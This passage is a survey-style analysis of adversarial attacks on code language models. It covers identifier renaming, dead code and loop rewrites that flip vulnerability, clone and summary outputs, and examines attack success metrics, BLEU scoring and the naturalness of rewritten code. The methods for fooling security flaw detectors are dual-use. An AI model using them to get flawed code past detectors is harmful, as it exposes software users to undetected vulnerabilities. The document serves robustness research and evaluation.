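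The plain request's success on BigVul suggests that the detectors there rely on fragile features. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues applied each rule once. Adding redundant brackets flipped 54% of CodeT5's correct answers on BigVul but 2.5% on Devign. Redundant brackets have nothing to do with security flaws, so the BigVul detector was probably using some surface feature of the text that the rewriting changed. Jung and colleagues also wrote a mechanical version of the 19 rules, but they compared it with the language model only on how varied the output was, so it is unclear how much of the plain request's success depends on using a language model.

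AdvCodeGen's average success rate was far above those of ALERT (16.09%), CARROT (11.44%) and CODA (16.64%) in the same experiments, but the older attacks did much better elsewhere. Against CodeT5 on Devign, CODA succeeded 98.87% of the time in its own paper, 95.02% in the *HogVul* preprint and 29.43% in these experiments. Jung and colleagues limited the older attacks to 40 rounds with up to five candidates per token, attacked only flawed functions, and removed near-duplicates from the test set. Any of these choices could have lowered the rate, so much of the gap between AdvCodeGen and the older attacks may come from the setup.

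Neither BigVul nor Devign has unit tests, so Jung and colleagues checked behaviour on 160 C++ programming problems instead. All 160 programs passed their tests after one rewrite, and 149 passed after four. About 7% therefore broke, even though the problems were short and self-contained. The team traced failures by hand to ambiguous new names and changed types.

Duan and colleagues' Strike, from September 2026, uses a language model more narrowly. It splits the program into blocks and asks the model for ten rewrites of each, first adding dead code, then changing loops and branches, then reordering statements. Each stage starts from the best program found in the previous one. Strike ends with a greedy renaming search, which accepts up to two unhelpful renamings in a row in case later ones work better. The language model adds only four to five requests per program on average. On clone detection,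 Strike succeeded 35.50% of the time and CODA 24.55%.

Strike's success rate on defect detection was 98.54%, but it is uncertain which dataset the detectors were trained and tested on. Duan and colleagues say they used Juliet, an artificial dataset on which ALERT and BeamAttack hardly ever succeeded in Du and colleagues' tests. However, Duan and colleagues' training, validation and test sets total 27,318 functions, the same number as Devign has in CodeXGLUE, and their accuracy for CodeBERT, 63.76%, is the same as Tian and colleagues report for Devign.

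### Structure alone and structure with names

Tian et al. and Duan et al. each ran their attacks with one kind of change switched off. The table shows success rates averaged over tasks.

| Attack | Victim | Structure only | Names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | CodeBERT | 35.14% | 62.73% | 73.04% |
| CODA | GraphCodeBERT | 26.24% | 62.41% | 73.62% |
| CODA | CodeT5 | 38.21% | 50.74% | 70.96% |
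| Strike | CodeBERT | 28.89% | 63.04% | 76.95% |
| Strike | CodeGPT | 29.31% | 53.23% | 65.86% |
| Strike | CodeT5 | 37.52% | 48.38% | 64.74% |

Structural rewrites alone succeeded roughly half as often as renaming in most results, and an attack that changes only coding style also scored low in Du and colleagues' comparison. Tian and colleagues suggest that structural rewrites succeed less often because every program has names, but not every program has a structure that the rules can rewrite. Adding structural rewrites to renaming still raised the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

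Combining structural changes with renaming helps about as much as two independent attempts would. For CODA against CodeBERT, changing structure alone fails on 65% of programs and renaming alone fails on 37%. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 24%, and the combined attack would succeed on 76%. The actual rate was 73%. The same calculation comes within about three points of the actual rate in every row. This check is rough because it uses averages over tasks, and because programs that are easy to attack one way are probably easy to attack the other way too. That overlap would lower the expected rate and leave room for a modest real interaction. But most of the benefit seems to come from having a second, different way to change the model's answer.

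Structural changes chosen at random do not always make an attack more successful. When CODA chose its structural rules at random and then renamed as usual, its success rates against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were no better than with renaming alone (63% and 62%). Against CodeT5, however, random structural changes raised the success rate from 51% to 58%.

How well structural changes work on their own depends on the detector's training data. In the HogVul experiments, DIP's dead code succeeded less often than ALERT's renaming on Devign (54% against 80%, averaged over the three victim models) but more often on DiverseVul (67% against 50%) and BigVul (65% against 53%). In AdvCodeGen's results, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop likewise flipped more of CodeT5's correct answers on BigVul (75%) than on Devign (25%).

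## Deciding when an attack has succeeded

CODA's success rate against CodeT5 on Devign ranged from 29% to 99% across three studies. Success rates vary between studies partly because the attacks and victim models differ, and partly because researchers make different choices about which programs to attack and what to accept as a wrong answer.

### Attack success rate and its denominator

Attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction. The numerator is the number of programs for which the attack found an adversarial example. For ALERT, Yang and colleagues define the rate as

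```
ASR = |{x in X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|
```

M is the victim model, and x′ is the program that the attack produces from x. The set X contains only programs that the victim classifies correctly and that have at least one local variable. Du and colleagues also skip misclassified programs and programs without identifiers. Both exclusions are reasonable, since an attack should not be credited with a mistake the model was already making and a renaming attack needs something to rename, but they change the result.

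Suppose a detector correctly classifies 640 of the 1,000 functions in a test set. Of those 640, 600 have a local variable, and the attack flips the answer on 300.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, with a local variable | 300/600 | 50% |
| Correctly classified | 300/640 | 47% |
| Whole test set | 300/1,000 | 30% |
| Whole test set, with earlier mistakes counted as successes | 660/1,000 | 66% |

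The last row is the detector's error rate under attack. Its complement, 34%, is the accuracy under attack, which matters most to someone who relies on the detector because it includes ordinary mistakes. ASR leaves these out, so ranking detectors by ASR can put the worse one first. If a second detector classifies 950 functions correctly, all with local variables, and the attack flips 570, its ASR is 60%, higher than the first detector's 50%. But the second detector still gets 380 functions right under attack, compared with 340 for the first.

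A detector that labels every function clean misses every flaw, yet its attack success rate (ASR) is 0% because no rewrite changes its answer. Some attacks, including AdvCodeGen, start only from flawed functions that the detector has caught. The always-clean detector catches none, so its ASR is undefined rather than a perfect 0%.

Other studies report the change in accuracy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, applied fixed kinds of rewrite to C and C++ functions and measured how much the accuracy of six large language models changed. In this measure, new mistakes and corrected ones cancel out. If a model is right on 60 of 100 functions, and the rewrites break 15 answers and correct 15 others, its accuracy does not change, but the ASR is 25%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% on C and rose by 6.7% on C++, in relative terms. They attribute the rise largely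 to low accuracy on one group of functions before the rewrites, which left many mistakes to correct.

### Wrong summaries

Summaries have no single right answer, so most researchers score them with BLEU. BLEU calculates what share of a summary's single words, word pairs, three-word sequences and four-word sequences also occur in a reference summary, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the summary is shorter than the reference. Papers usually report BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

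Du and colleagues count an attack on a summarization model as successful if the new summary's BLEU score is zero, which they take to mean that it does not match the reference at all. That is true only of smoothed versions of BLEU. Plain BLEU multiplies the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference, so a summary with most of the right words still scores zero if no four-word sequence matches.

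Even a correct summary can score a true zero. If the reference is "returns the largest element of the list", the summary "finds maximum value in an array" is correct but shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and the attack counts as a success. The summary "returns the smallest element of the list" is wrong but scores 49, so the attack counts as a failure.

The three victim models in Du and colleagues' study had average scores between 15 and 19 on ordinary code. Many of their summaries must have had little in common with the reference before any attack, and a small change in wording could reduce the scores of those summaries to zero.

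Another option is to measure how far BLEU falls, as ACCENT did. This takes the starting score into account, but it still penalises harmless rewording, and an average fall does not show whether a few summaries got much worse or all of them got slightly worse.

A judge would settle both examples above by checking whether the new summary describes the code correctly. Human judges are slow and sometimes disagree. A language model is cheaper, but if it is given the rewritten program, the new names may mislead it as they misled the victim model, so it should be given the original program instead.

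### Text similarity for generated code

Researchers have used the same kind of score for models that write code. Jha and Reddy (2022), in *CodeAttack*, attacked models that translate between C# and Java, repair faulty Java functions, or summarize code. Their attack finds the tokens with the most influence on the output and replaces or edits them using CodeBERT's suggestions. It may change up to 40% of the tokens. The attack succeeds if

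```
Q(F(x)) − Q(F(x′)) ≥ φ
```

F is the victim model, Q is the quality of its output compared with a reference answer, and φ is the drop in quality an attack must cause to succeed. Q is BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU, for code.

| Task | Victim | Score before | Score after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# to Java | CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 89.3% |
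| C# to Java | CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 97.7% |
| C# to Java | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 98.0% |
| Java repair | CodeT5 | 61.13 | 53.21 | 99.4% |
| Java repair | CodeBERT | 61.33 | 52.02 | 99.4% |
| Java repair | GraphCodeBERT | 62.16 | 51.97 | 99.5% |
| PHP summaries | CodeT5 | 20.06 | 11.06 | 82.8% |
| PHP summaries | CodeBERT | 19.76 | 10.88 | 88.3% |

An attack's success rate is a poor measure of the damage it does. Repair has the highest success rates, but its scores fall by only 8 to 10 points. Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is the easiest task to attack, because its scores fall furthest. A success rate above 99% with an average fall of 8 points suggests that fairly small drops counted as successes.

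Many of the rewritten programs are also invalid. Three annotators checked a sample and found 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java and 76% of the Python syntactically correct. In one C# example, the attack changed the parameter `byte b` to `bytes b`, but C# has no built-in `bytes` type. Invalid programs do not preserve behaviour, so the rates in the table are not comparable with those of renaming attacks.

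Text similarity has a further problem when the rewrite is valid. A good translator keeps the names it is given, so if an attack renames a variable in the source, a correct translation will contain the new name and look less like the old reference. Here is a reference translation with two possible outputs:

```java
int total = a + b; return total;     // reference
int amount = a + b; return amount;   // correct: the attack renamed total
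int total = a - b; return total;     // wrong
```

If each name and symbol counts as a word, the correct output has a BLEU score of 56 and the wrong one 66. CodeBLEU also compares data flow, which should depend less on names, but matching tokens still count towards its score. Scoring repairs this way has a similar weakness. A fix often changes only a few tokens, so a model that returned the faulty function unchanged would still closely match the reference.

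### Unit tests and the worst case

Running the generated code avoids these problems, because a test checks what the code does. *ReCode* gives an example with CodeGen, a code generation model with 16 billion weights. The model correctly completed a function called `remove_lowercase`. When the function was renamed `removeLowercase`, the model's completion converted the whole string to lower case and failed the tests.

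*ReCode* creates s random variants of each prompt for each kind of change, with s = 5 in the main experiments. The model passes only if its code is correct for every variant. If the model gives one answer per prompt, the three measures are:

```
Robust Pass     = share of problems solved on all s variants
Robust Drop     = (Pass − Robust Pass) / Pass
Robust Relative = (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right) / all problems
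```

Pass is the share of problems the model solves from the original prompts. A problem counts as right-to-wrong if the model solves the original but fails on at least one variant, and as wrong-to-right if it fails on the original but solves at least one variant.

For example, suppose a model solves 60 of 100 original problems, and for 36 of those 60 it also solves all five variants. Of the 40 problems it originally failed, there are 10 for which it solves at least one variant but not all five. Robust Pass is 36%, Robust Drop is 24/60, or 40%, and Robust Relative is (24 + 10)/100, or 34%. In this example, Robust Drop equals the ASR of an attacker who tries five random variants and needs only one to work.

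Researchers can also sample n answers for each variant and allow the model k tries. The formula then becomes

```
RP_s@k = average over x of [1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)]
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and r is the number of sampling rounds, out of n, in which the model answered all s variants of problem x correctly. The bracketed expression is the probability that k rounds drawn at random include at least one of those r rounds.

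The table shows the results for the 16-billion-weight CodeGen model trained on Python. For code syntax and format, the prompt includes the first half of a correct solution, so the original pass rates are higher.

| What changes | HumanEval: Pass | HumanEval: Robust Pass | MBPP: Pass | MBPP: Robust Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
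| Code syntax, including variable names | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

The test behind the fall from 57.1% to 3.8% is very strict. The syntax category has six kinds of change with five variants each, and the model must pass on all 30. If each variant had an independent 90% chance of passing, the model would pass all of them only 4% of the time. Real variants of one problem are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model can have a very low Robust Pass rate and still do well on most variants.

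In another respect, the test is mild because it generates variants at random instead of using the model's answers to search for worse ones. *ReCode* leaves out such searches because they take more computation and the naturalness of their results is harder to control. When *ReCode* raised s, the number of random variants per prompt, from 1 to 10, the measured drop in performance grew but began to level off. An attacker who searched the same space would probably find more failures.

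Tests can mislead too. Weak tests pass wrong code, as Dristi and Dwyer found with language models' rewrites. Strict tests can fail code for reasons unrelated to the attack. In translation experiments by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3, a model with 235 billion weights, passed 88% of tasks from Java to Python but only 56% from Python to Java. The rewrites then removed 38% of the Python-to-Java passes. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to Qwen3 not writing its Java methods in the form the test framework required. Showing the model a few examples helped.

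### How studies from 2025 score generated code

Several studies from 2025 adopted the measures from *ReCode* with slight changes. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses the robust pass rate for translation from C to Rust. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses five variants with one answer each. It also adds a partial-case measure, which requires the model to pass only some of the variants. This distinguishes a model that fails on one variant from a model that fails on all of them.

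Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, report all three measures for models including Llama 3 and CodeLlama. They rank models by Robust Pass first and use the other two to break ties, which favours stronger models. In the *ReCode* experiments, the 16-billion-weight CodeGen model had a higher average Robust Pass than the 2-billion-weight model (21.7% against 17.4%), but the result also changed on a larger share of problems (35.9% against 27.9%). Liu and colleagues also describe s as a random seed, set to 5, and say they changed each input once per kind of rewrite. If they tested only one variant where *ReCode* tested five, the two sets of robust pass rates are not comparable.

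Some evaluations still use text similarity. Wu and colleagues scored one translation benchmark with tests and another with BLEU, as its creators had done. On the second, they also used CodeBLEU and a character-by-character match that gives partial credit. Both metrics made the large language models look more robust than BLEU did, especially when the attack replaced the function's signature. This could happen if correct translations copied the new signature and lost BLEU points for it. Another attack in that benchmark deletes part of the program's syntax tree. The remaining program may behave differently, in which case a lower score against the old reference does not show that the model made a mistake.

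### Five attacks in one comparison

Du and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare attacks under one set of rules. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART (a model that both reads and generates code) for clone detection, defect detection and summarization, then attacked up to 4,000 test programs per task. In all, they attacked more than 150,000 programs using over 100 million queries.

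MHM, WIR-Random, ACCENT and ALERT rename identifiers. The fifth attack, StyleTransfer, applies eight rewrites of coding style, some of which can change the program's behaviour. The success rates in the table are averages over the three models.

| Attack | Clone detection | Defect detection | Summarization | Overall ASR | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 |
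| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 |

MHM had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. ACCENT beat it against PLBART on both detection tasks. StyleTransfer rarely fooled a clone detector, and Du and colleagues suggest that the training data for clone detection already contains pairs that differ in the ways StyleTransfer changes code. CodeGPT was the hardest model to fool in 11 of 15 comparisons.

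Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates usually need more queries. MHM fits this pattern, but ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate. Query counts also don't fully reflect running time. StyleTransfer took the longest by far because it spends much of its time rewriting code.

They also conclude that summarization models are less robust than classifiers, since the five attacks succeeded on 52% of summaries on average and on less than 25% of programs in the other two tasks. This comparison is weak because a wrong label and a BLEU score of zero are different kinds of failure, and the summaries had low scores before the attacks.

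### Why a success rate does not carry over

Yang and colleagues tested ALERT against CodeBERT, and so did Du and colleagues in their comparison. For defect detection, Yang and colleagues used Devign, whereas Du and colleagues used the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite for evaluating vulnerability detection tools. For clone detection, both teams used the same filtered sample of BigCloneBench. The figures before the attack are accuracy, except for Du and colleagues' clone detection figure, which is an F1 score.

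| Study | Task and data | Before attack | ALERT | MHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Defects, Devign | 63.76% | 53.62% | 35.66% |
| Du and colleagues | Defects, OWASP | 98.70% | 4.23% | 57.12% |
| Yang and colleagues | Clones, BigCloneBench | 96.97% | 27.79% | 20.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Clones, BigCloneBench | 96.32% | 14.48% | 47.13% |

ALERT's success rate on defect detection is almost 13 times as high on Devign as on OWASP. The most likely reason is the Devign detector's low confidence. A detector with 55% confidence in the right label changes its answer after a drop of just over five points, while one with 99% confidence needs a drop of just over 49. Neither team tested this explanation, and the programs in the two datasets also differ in language and origin.

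If every correctly classified function has a local variable, the Devign detector is about 30% accurate under ALERT's attack, which is worse than always answering "clean". The OWASP detector is about 95% accurate under the same attack.

On clone detection, ALERT's success rate in one study is about half that in the other, although the data and the victim's accuracy before the attack are nearly the same in both. The victim's accuracy therefore does not explain the whole gap. The two teams trained their victims separately, which may account for some of it.

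The ranking of the attacks also reverses between the two studies, probably because only Du and colleagues let MHM use its own vocabulary of names. Either paper alone would give a reader the wrong idea of which search is stronger in general.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare two attacks, researchers need to run them against the same trained victim, on the same programs, with the same rule for success. To compare two victims, they should report each one's accuracy next to its attack success rate. They can also attack only the programs that both victims classify correctly, so that neither looks more robust because the hard programs it misclassified were left out.

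The candidate names matter as much as the search. Du and colleagues gave the renaming attacks about 30 candidates per identifier, which equalises the number of candidates but not how much they differ from the original name. Thirty random names from a large vocabulary differ more from the original than thirty names that a language model scores as plausible. Comparisons of search methods should use the same candidate list for every method, and comparisons of complete attacks should also report how natural the resulting names are.

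The query budget can also change how attacks rank. Dividing the overall success rates in Du and colleagues' table by the queries gives about 2.3 programs fooled per 1,000 queries for ACCENT, 1.8 for WIR-Random, 0.4 for MHM and 0.1 for ALERT. An attacker who wants to use few queries and needs any program that works would choose ACCENT, while one who must get a particular program past the detector would choose MHM. A plot of success rate against queries would serve both. It would also avoid the ambiguity of average query counts, which understate the queries a method uses if they leave out failed searches, since those usually run to their limit.

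A model is robust on a program if it gives the right answer for every permitted rewrite, but an attack tries only some of them. For the five-variable function with 28.6 million renamed versions, a search that makes 2,000 queries tests about 0.007% of them. If the search fails, an untested version may still flip the answer. ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of programs for which some permitted rewrite would flip the model's answer.

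The OWASP detector shows how low that bound can be. ALERT fooled it on only 4.23% of programs, but MHM fooled it on 57.12%, so ALERT's result alone would have made the detector look robust. ALERT and BeamAttack hardly ever succeeded against the detectors that Du and colleagues trained on Juliet. Those detectors have not been checked in the same way, because Du and colleagues ran only those two attacks on them, and both take their candidate names from CodeBERT.

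## Whether rewritten code looks natural to programmers

In the comparison by Du and colleagues, MHM fooled the models on almost three times as many programs as ALERT, partly because it could use any name in its vocabulary. Whether that makes MHM the better attack depends on whether a rewrite that renames `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` should count. The renaming doesn't change what the program does, so researchers who want to exclude such names add a second condition, called naturalness, which requires the rewritten program to look like something a programmer would write.

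### The case for the condition and the case against

Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to produce natural-looking code because developers rely on names as well as operations, while a compiler needs only the operations. They cite a finding that reviewers in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad identifier names or broken coding conventions, and argue that adversarial code with strange names may not pass review.

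That argument is good for an attacker who submits a patch to somebody else's project, but weak for one who publishes their own package, because nobody reviews the names there. The 21.7% also combines naming with other conventions, so it doesn't show how often a name alone got a patch rejected.

ACCENT keeps new names close to the old ones because a very different name can justify a different summary. This is true only when the code is ambiguous without the names. For example, a division could compute a speed or a density, and only the names show which. But if an attack renames `total` to `product` in a loop that adds numbers, a summary that mentions a product is wrong.

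Renaming a local variable neither adds nor removes a buffer overflow, so it should not change a defect detector's prediction. In authorship attribution, however, names are legitimate evidence. Entrants in a programming contest all solve the same problems, so a program's behaviour does not help identify its author. Renaming variables in this task falsifies evidence of authorship more than it tests whether a model understands code.

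The argument against requiring rewritten code to look natural is that odd names are common in real code. Minifiers shorten names in JavaScript files to save bandwidth, decompilers invent names for the code they recover from compiled programs, and companies scramble names to protect their software. Hand-written code also contains odd names. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues extracted variable names from 1,000 popular GitHub projects in five languages and found that several single letters besides `i` are widely used. A flaw detector that works only on well-named code will miss flaws in all these kinds of code.

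Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, measured how much results for bug-repair models change when rewritten code must look natural. They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. They turned the interviews into written criteria, which ten developers applied to 1,178 rewrites of 225 real bugs, made using 18 hand-made rules from earlier papers. The developers judged 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural, with the rest in between. One unnatural rewrite renamed `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

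Natural rewrites made up 52.4% of the inputs that changed a repair model's results, a little less than their share of all the rewrites. By that rough comparison, a rewrite that the developers did not call natural was about 1.3 times as likely as a natural one to change the results. The natural rewrites alone still changed the models' results on between 8.8% and 29.4% of the bugs, so the weakness is not limited to code with strange names. A study that ignores naturalness exaggerates the weakness and can rank the models differently.

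### How names affect human readers

Bad variable names affect programmers too, so it may be unfair to expect a model to be immune to them. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from popular libraries, with the method names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others started with `a`, `b`, `c` and got the real names back in two steps.

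In Avidan and Feitelson's study, the original names helped developers a great deal with three of the methods. Developers who had them explained a method that reverses part of an array in 2.5 to 8 minutes, while those who started with letters in place of names took 7 to 19. For the other three methods, the names gave no significant advantage, and in two cases they did harm. One method swaps individual characters in a string for others. Two of the four developers who saw its parameter names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, decided that it replaces one string with another and did not change their minds, while everyone who started with letters got it right. The groups were tiny, and the developers who started with letters eventually saw the real names, so these results are closer to case studies than to measurements. Still, Avidan and Feitelson had not gone looking for bad names. *Considerations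 and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, a 2021 guide to running such experiments, warns that code which looks fine to researchers can mislead their subjects.

Larger studies have also found that good names help, at least when the task requires understanding the code. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The names made no difference when the developers looked for a syntax error.

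Unlike these experiments, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately misleading names. Fifty computer science undergraduates read short Python and JavaScript functions and were asked what each would return for a given input. Some functions had their original variable names, some had meaningless ones, and some had real names taken from unrelated code. In one of the misleading versions, the function `fibfib` became `smoothArea` and its parameter `n` became `_lastNSecs`. No student saw the same function twice.

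| Names | Python, correct | JavaScript, correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 29 of 67 (43.3%) | 40.5% |
| Meaningless | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 10 of 47 (21.3%) | 38.7% |
| Misleading | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 16 of 61 (26.2%) | 38.0% |

Renaming hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy rose by 15 points in Python and fell by 22 in JavaScript, and it is hard to say why. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names tempted students to guess and that removing them made students read more carefully. But with about 60 answers in each group, the Python gain has a standard error of about nine points, so it could be chance. The JavaScript drop is harder to attribute to chance. The baseline is also unusual, because the researchers replaced the function's name with `myFunct` even in the "original" versions, which removed the most informative name.

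The effect on time is clearer. Students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on altered code. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, which was unusual in the experiment. Apparently some students trusted the names and answered quickly, while others traced the code and got it right.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) splits the same answers by experience. Beginners answered 34.2% correctly with the original names and 26.3% with the misleading ones, while the most experienced students rose from 40.5% to 55.6%. The 55.6% is 15 correct answers out of 27, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. None of the seven small open models in the study showed the same rise on the same functions.

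Misleading names also cause professional programmers to make mistakes, so a model's errors on such names don't by themselves prove that it fails to understand code. But programmers who take their time can follow the code and ignore the names, and it seems reasonable to expect the same of a tool that looks for security flaws.

### Four automatic measures

Asking people is slow, so papers on attacks usually measure how far a rewrite has moved from the original. Du and colleagues used four measures:

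```
ICR = Σ nᵢ / Σ mᵢ
TCR = changed tokens / all tokens
ACS = average of cos(E(x), E(x′))
AED = average number of character edits from old tokens to new
```

The identifier change rate (ICR) is the share of identifiers that the attack changed, and the token change rate (TCR) is the equivalent for tokens. Average code similarity (ACS) is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CodeBERT computes for the original and rewritten programs. Average edit distance (AED) measures the number of edits between the two programs. A careful rewrite should have a high ACS and low values for the other three.

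ICR and TCR don't measure how natural a new name looks. For example, the function `buffer_empty` has 17 tokens and one local variable, `buffer`, which occurs twice. ALERT renames the variable `queue`, and MHM renames it `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Both rewrites change 100% of the local variables (ICR) and 2 of the 17 tokens, or 12% (TCR).

Edit distance can distinguish between `queue` and `qmp_async_cmd_handler` as replacements for `buffer`, since the first is four edits away and the second is 19. But it measures only spelling, so a name can be close to the original and still make no sense. One attack changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, which is two edits away but contains a made-up word. BeamAttack changed `foundit` to `foundait`, a single edit.

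Embedding similarity should capture meaning better, but renaming leaves most of a program's tokens as they were, so the score barely changes. Averaged over the attacks, it was 0.9716 for CodeBERT, 0.9715 for PLBART and 0.9701 for CodeGPT. A CodeBERT-based score will also tend to favour ALERT and BeamAttack, whatever people think of the names, because both attacks choose names that a model such as CodeBERT already places close to the original.

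A deeper fault of all four measures is that they compare the new name with the old one and not with what programmers do. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) found that developers vary widely in what they call the same thing, so a name far from the original may be one a colleague would have picked. The original may also be bad. One of Avidan and Feitelson's methods has an integer variable misspelled as `targetSting`, which they suggest renaming `lengthToCopy`. That improvement would count as damage on ICR, TCR and AED.

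*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures with people's ratings of naturalness using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the examples in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and 0 when there is no relation. The correlation was −0.47 for edit distance, 0.46 for embedding similarity, −0.31 for TCR and −0.19 for ICR. The measures are related to people's ratings, but too weakly to replace them.

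Another approach measures how predictable the code is to a language model, on the theory that natural code is more predictable. Le-Cong and colleagues compare the model's average surprise per token before and after the rewrite. Their score ranks a natural rewrite above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing such scores requires examples of unnatural code, and *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024) had to create its own by inserting dead or confusing code into good programs. The test assumes that all such code is unnatural, which is probably true of the insertions but less so of similar code in real repositories.

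### Whether stronger attacks produce stranger code

Du and colleagues concluded that more effective attacks generally produce less natural code. They measured naturalness by identifier change rate, token change rate, average code similarity and average edit distance. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest success rates, but they also had the lowest similarity and the highest values on the other three measures. ACCENT had the best average token change rate, and ALERT did best on average on the other three measures. Du and colleagues suggest that random names work because models are trained on few programs with such names.

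Part of this pattern may come from how the change rates are calculated. On the Juliet data, ALERT's attack on CodeBERT has an identifier change rate (ICR) of 0.05%. Every successful renaming changes at least one identifier, so if the figure covered only successful examples, the programs would need an average of at least 2,000 identifiers each. It probably also includes programs on which the attack failed and changed nothing. If so, ICR rises with the success rate, and an attack that rarely succeeds will look natural by this measure. The token change rate (TCR) seems to have the same problem.

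ACS and AED are better evidence, and they show the same pattern, with some exceptions. ACCENT succeeded almost as often as WIR-Random, and its code stayed closer to the original. BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT but almost the same similarity (0.9871 against 0.9861) and edit distance (62.6 against 60.5). A better search can apparently raise the success rate without making names stranger. Edit distance also varied with the model attacked, averaging 127 for CodeGPT, the hardest to fool, 113 for CodeBERT and 110 for PLBART.

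### Asking programmers to rate the rewrites

Yang and colleagues ran the best-known study of how natural attacks look to people. They started with C functions from Devign that ALERT, MHM and a version of MHM restricted to ALERT's candidate names had all attacked successfully. Of these, 196 had at most 200 tokens and at least one variable that all three attacks had renamed, and they sampled 100 of those. Four non-author programmers saw each original next to each rewrite, with the changed variables highlighted, but did not know which attack had produced which rewrite. They rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

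ALERT's rewrites averaged 3.95 for naturalness, and those of the restricted MHM averaged slightly less. The original MHM averaged about 2, although the paper reports 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. The ranking is the same with either figure, and all four raters agreed on it.

The ranking is believable, but the 3.95 is harder to interpret because the statement combines two judgements. `queue` looks natural in `buffer_empty`, but a queue is not quite a buffer, and a rater has to give one score for both. The raters also did not score the original code, so we cannot know whether real names would have got 5 or 4.2. Sampling 100 functions makes the average fairly reliable for functions of that kind, but it does not make up for having only four raters. Short functions also have few variables, while an attack on a long function may rename many, and the odd names add up.

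Highlighting the changes probably makes the test stricter than real code review. A reviewer of new code has no original to compare it with and no highlighted changes. The study measures how acceptable a name is to someone already looking at it, but a reviewer might well skim past `foundait`.

Later panels fixed some of this. Duan and colleagues had 12 people each rate 330 pairs for naturalness and, separately, for similarity. They concluded that the rewrites from their attack, Strike, were natural and close to the originals. For *NatGVD*, whose attack rewrites structure but not names, ten people looked at an example of each rule. All ten said they wouldn't find such code strange in a project, though four had only seen others split conditions or turn while loops into for loops that way and wouldn't do it themselves. Six were experienced security researchers, so they were well placed to judge,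 but the panel saw tidy examples of the rules, not the output of a search that had applied several rules to one function.

### A language model as judge

Mu and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters and got much harsher ratings. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, defect detection and summarization, and had GPT-4 score more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5. They prompted it to consider whether each new name fits the variable's role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The shares in the table are simple averages over the nine combinations of model and task.

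| Attack | Average score | Share scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1.16 | 99% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 99% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 85% |
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 75% |

This is the basis for the paper's claim that over 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are detectable. The claim is generous, because GPT-4 was given both the original and the rewritten program, labelled as such, whereas a real detector would get only one program, with no label.

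ALERT's 1.94 is also two points below the 3.95 from Yang and colleagues' raters. The use of GPT-4 instead of human raters doesn't fully explain the gap. Mu and colleagues had six programmers rate the same examples, and their scores for ALERT's were within one point of GPT-4's 90% of the time, so their average must have been well below 3.95. The two groups of human raters saw different code (Java methods in one case, short C functions in the other) and answered different questions, and either could explain part of the gap. Naturalness ratings from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

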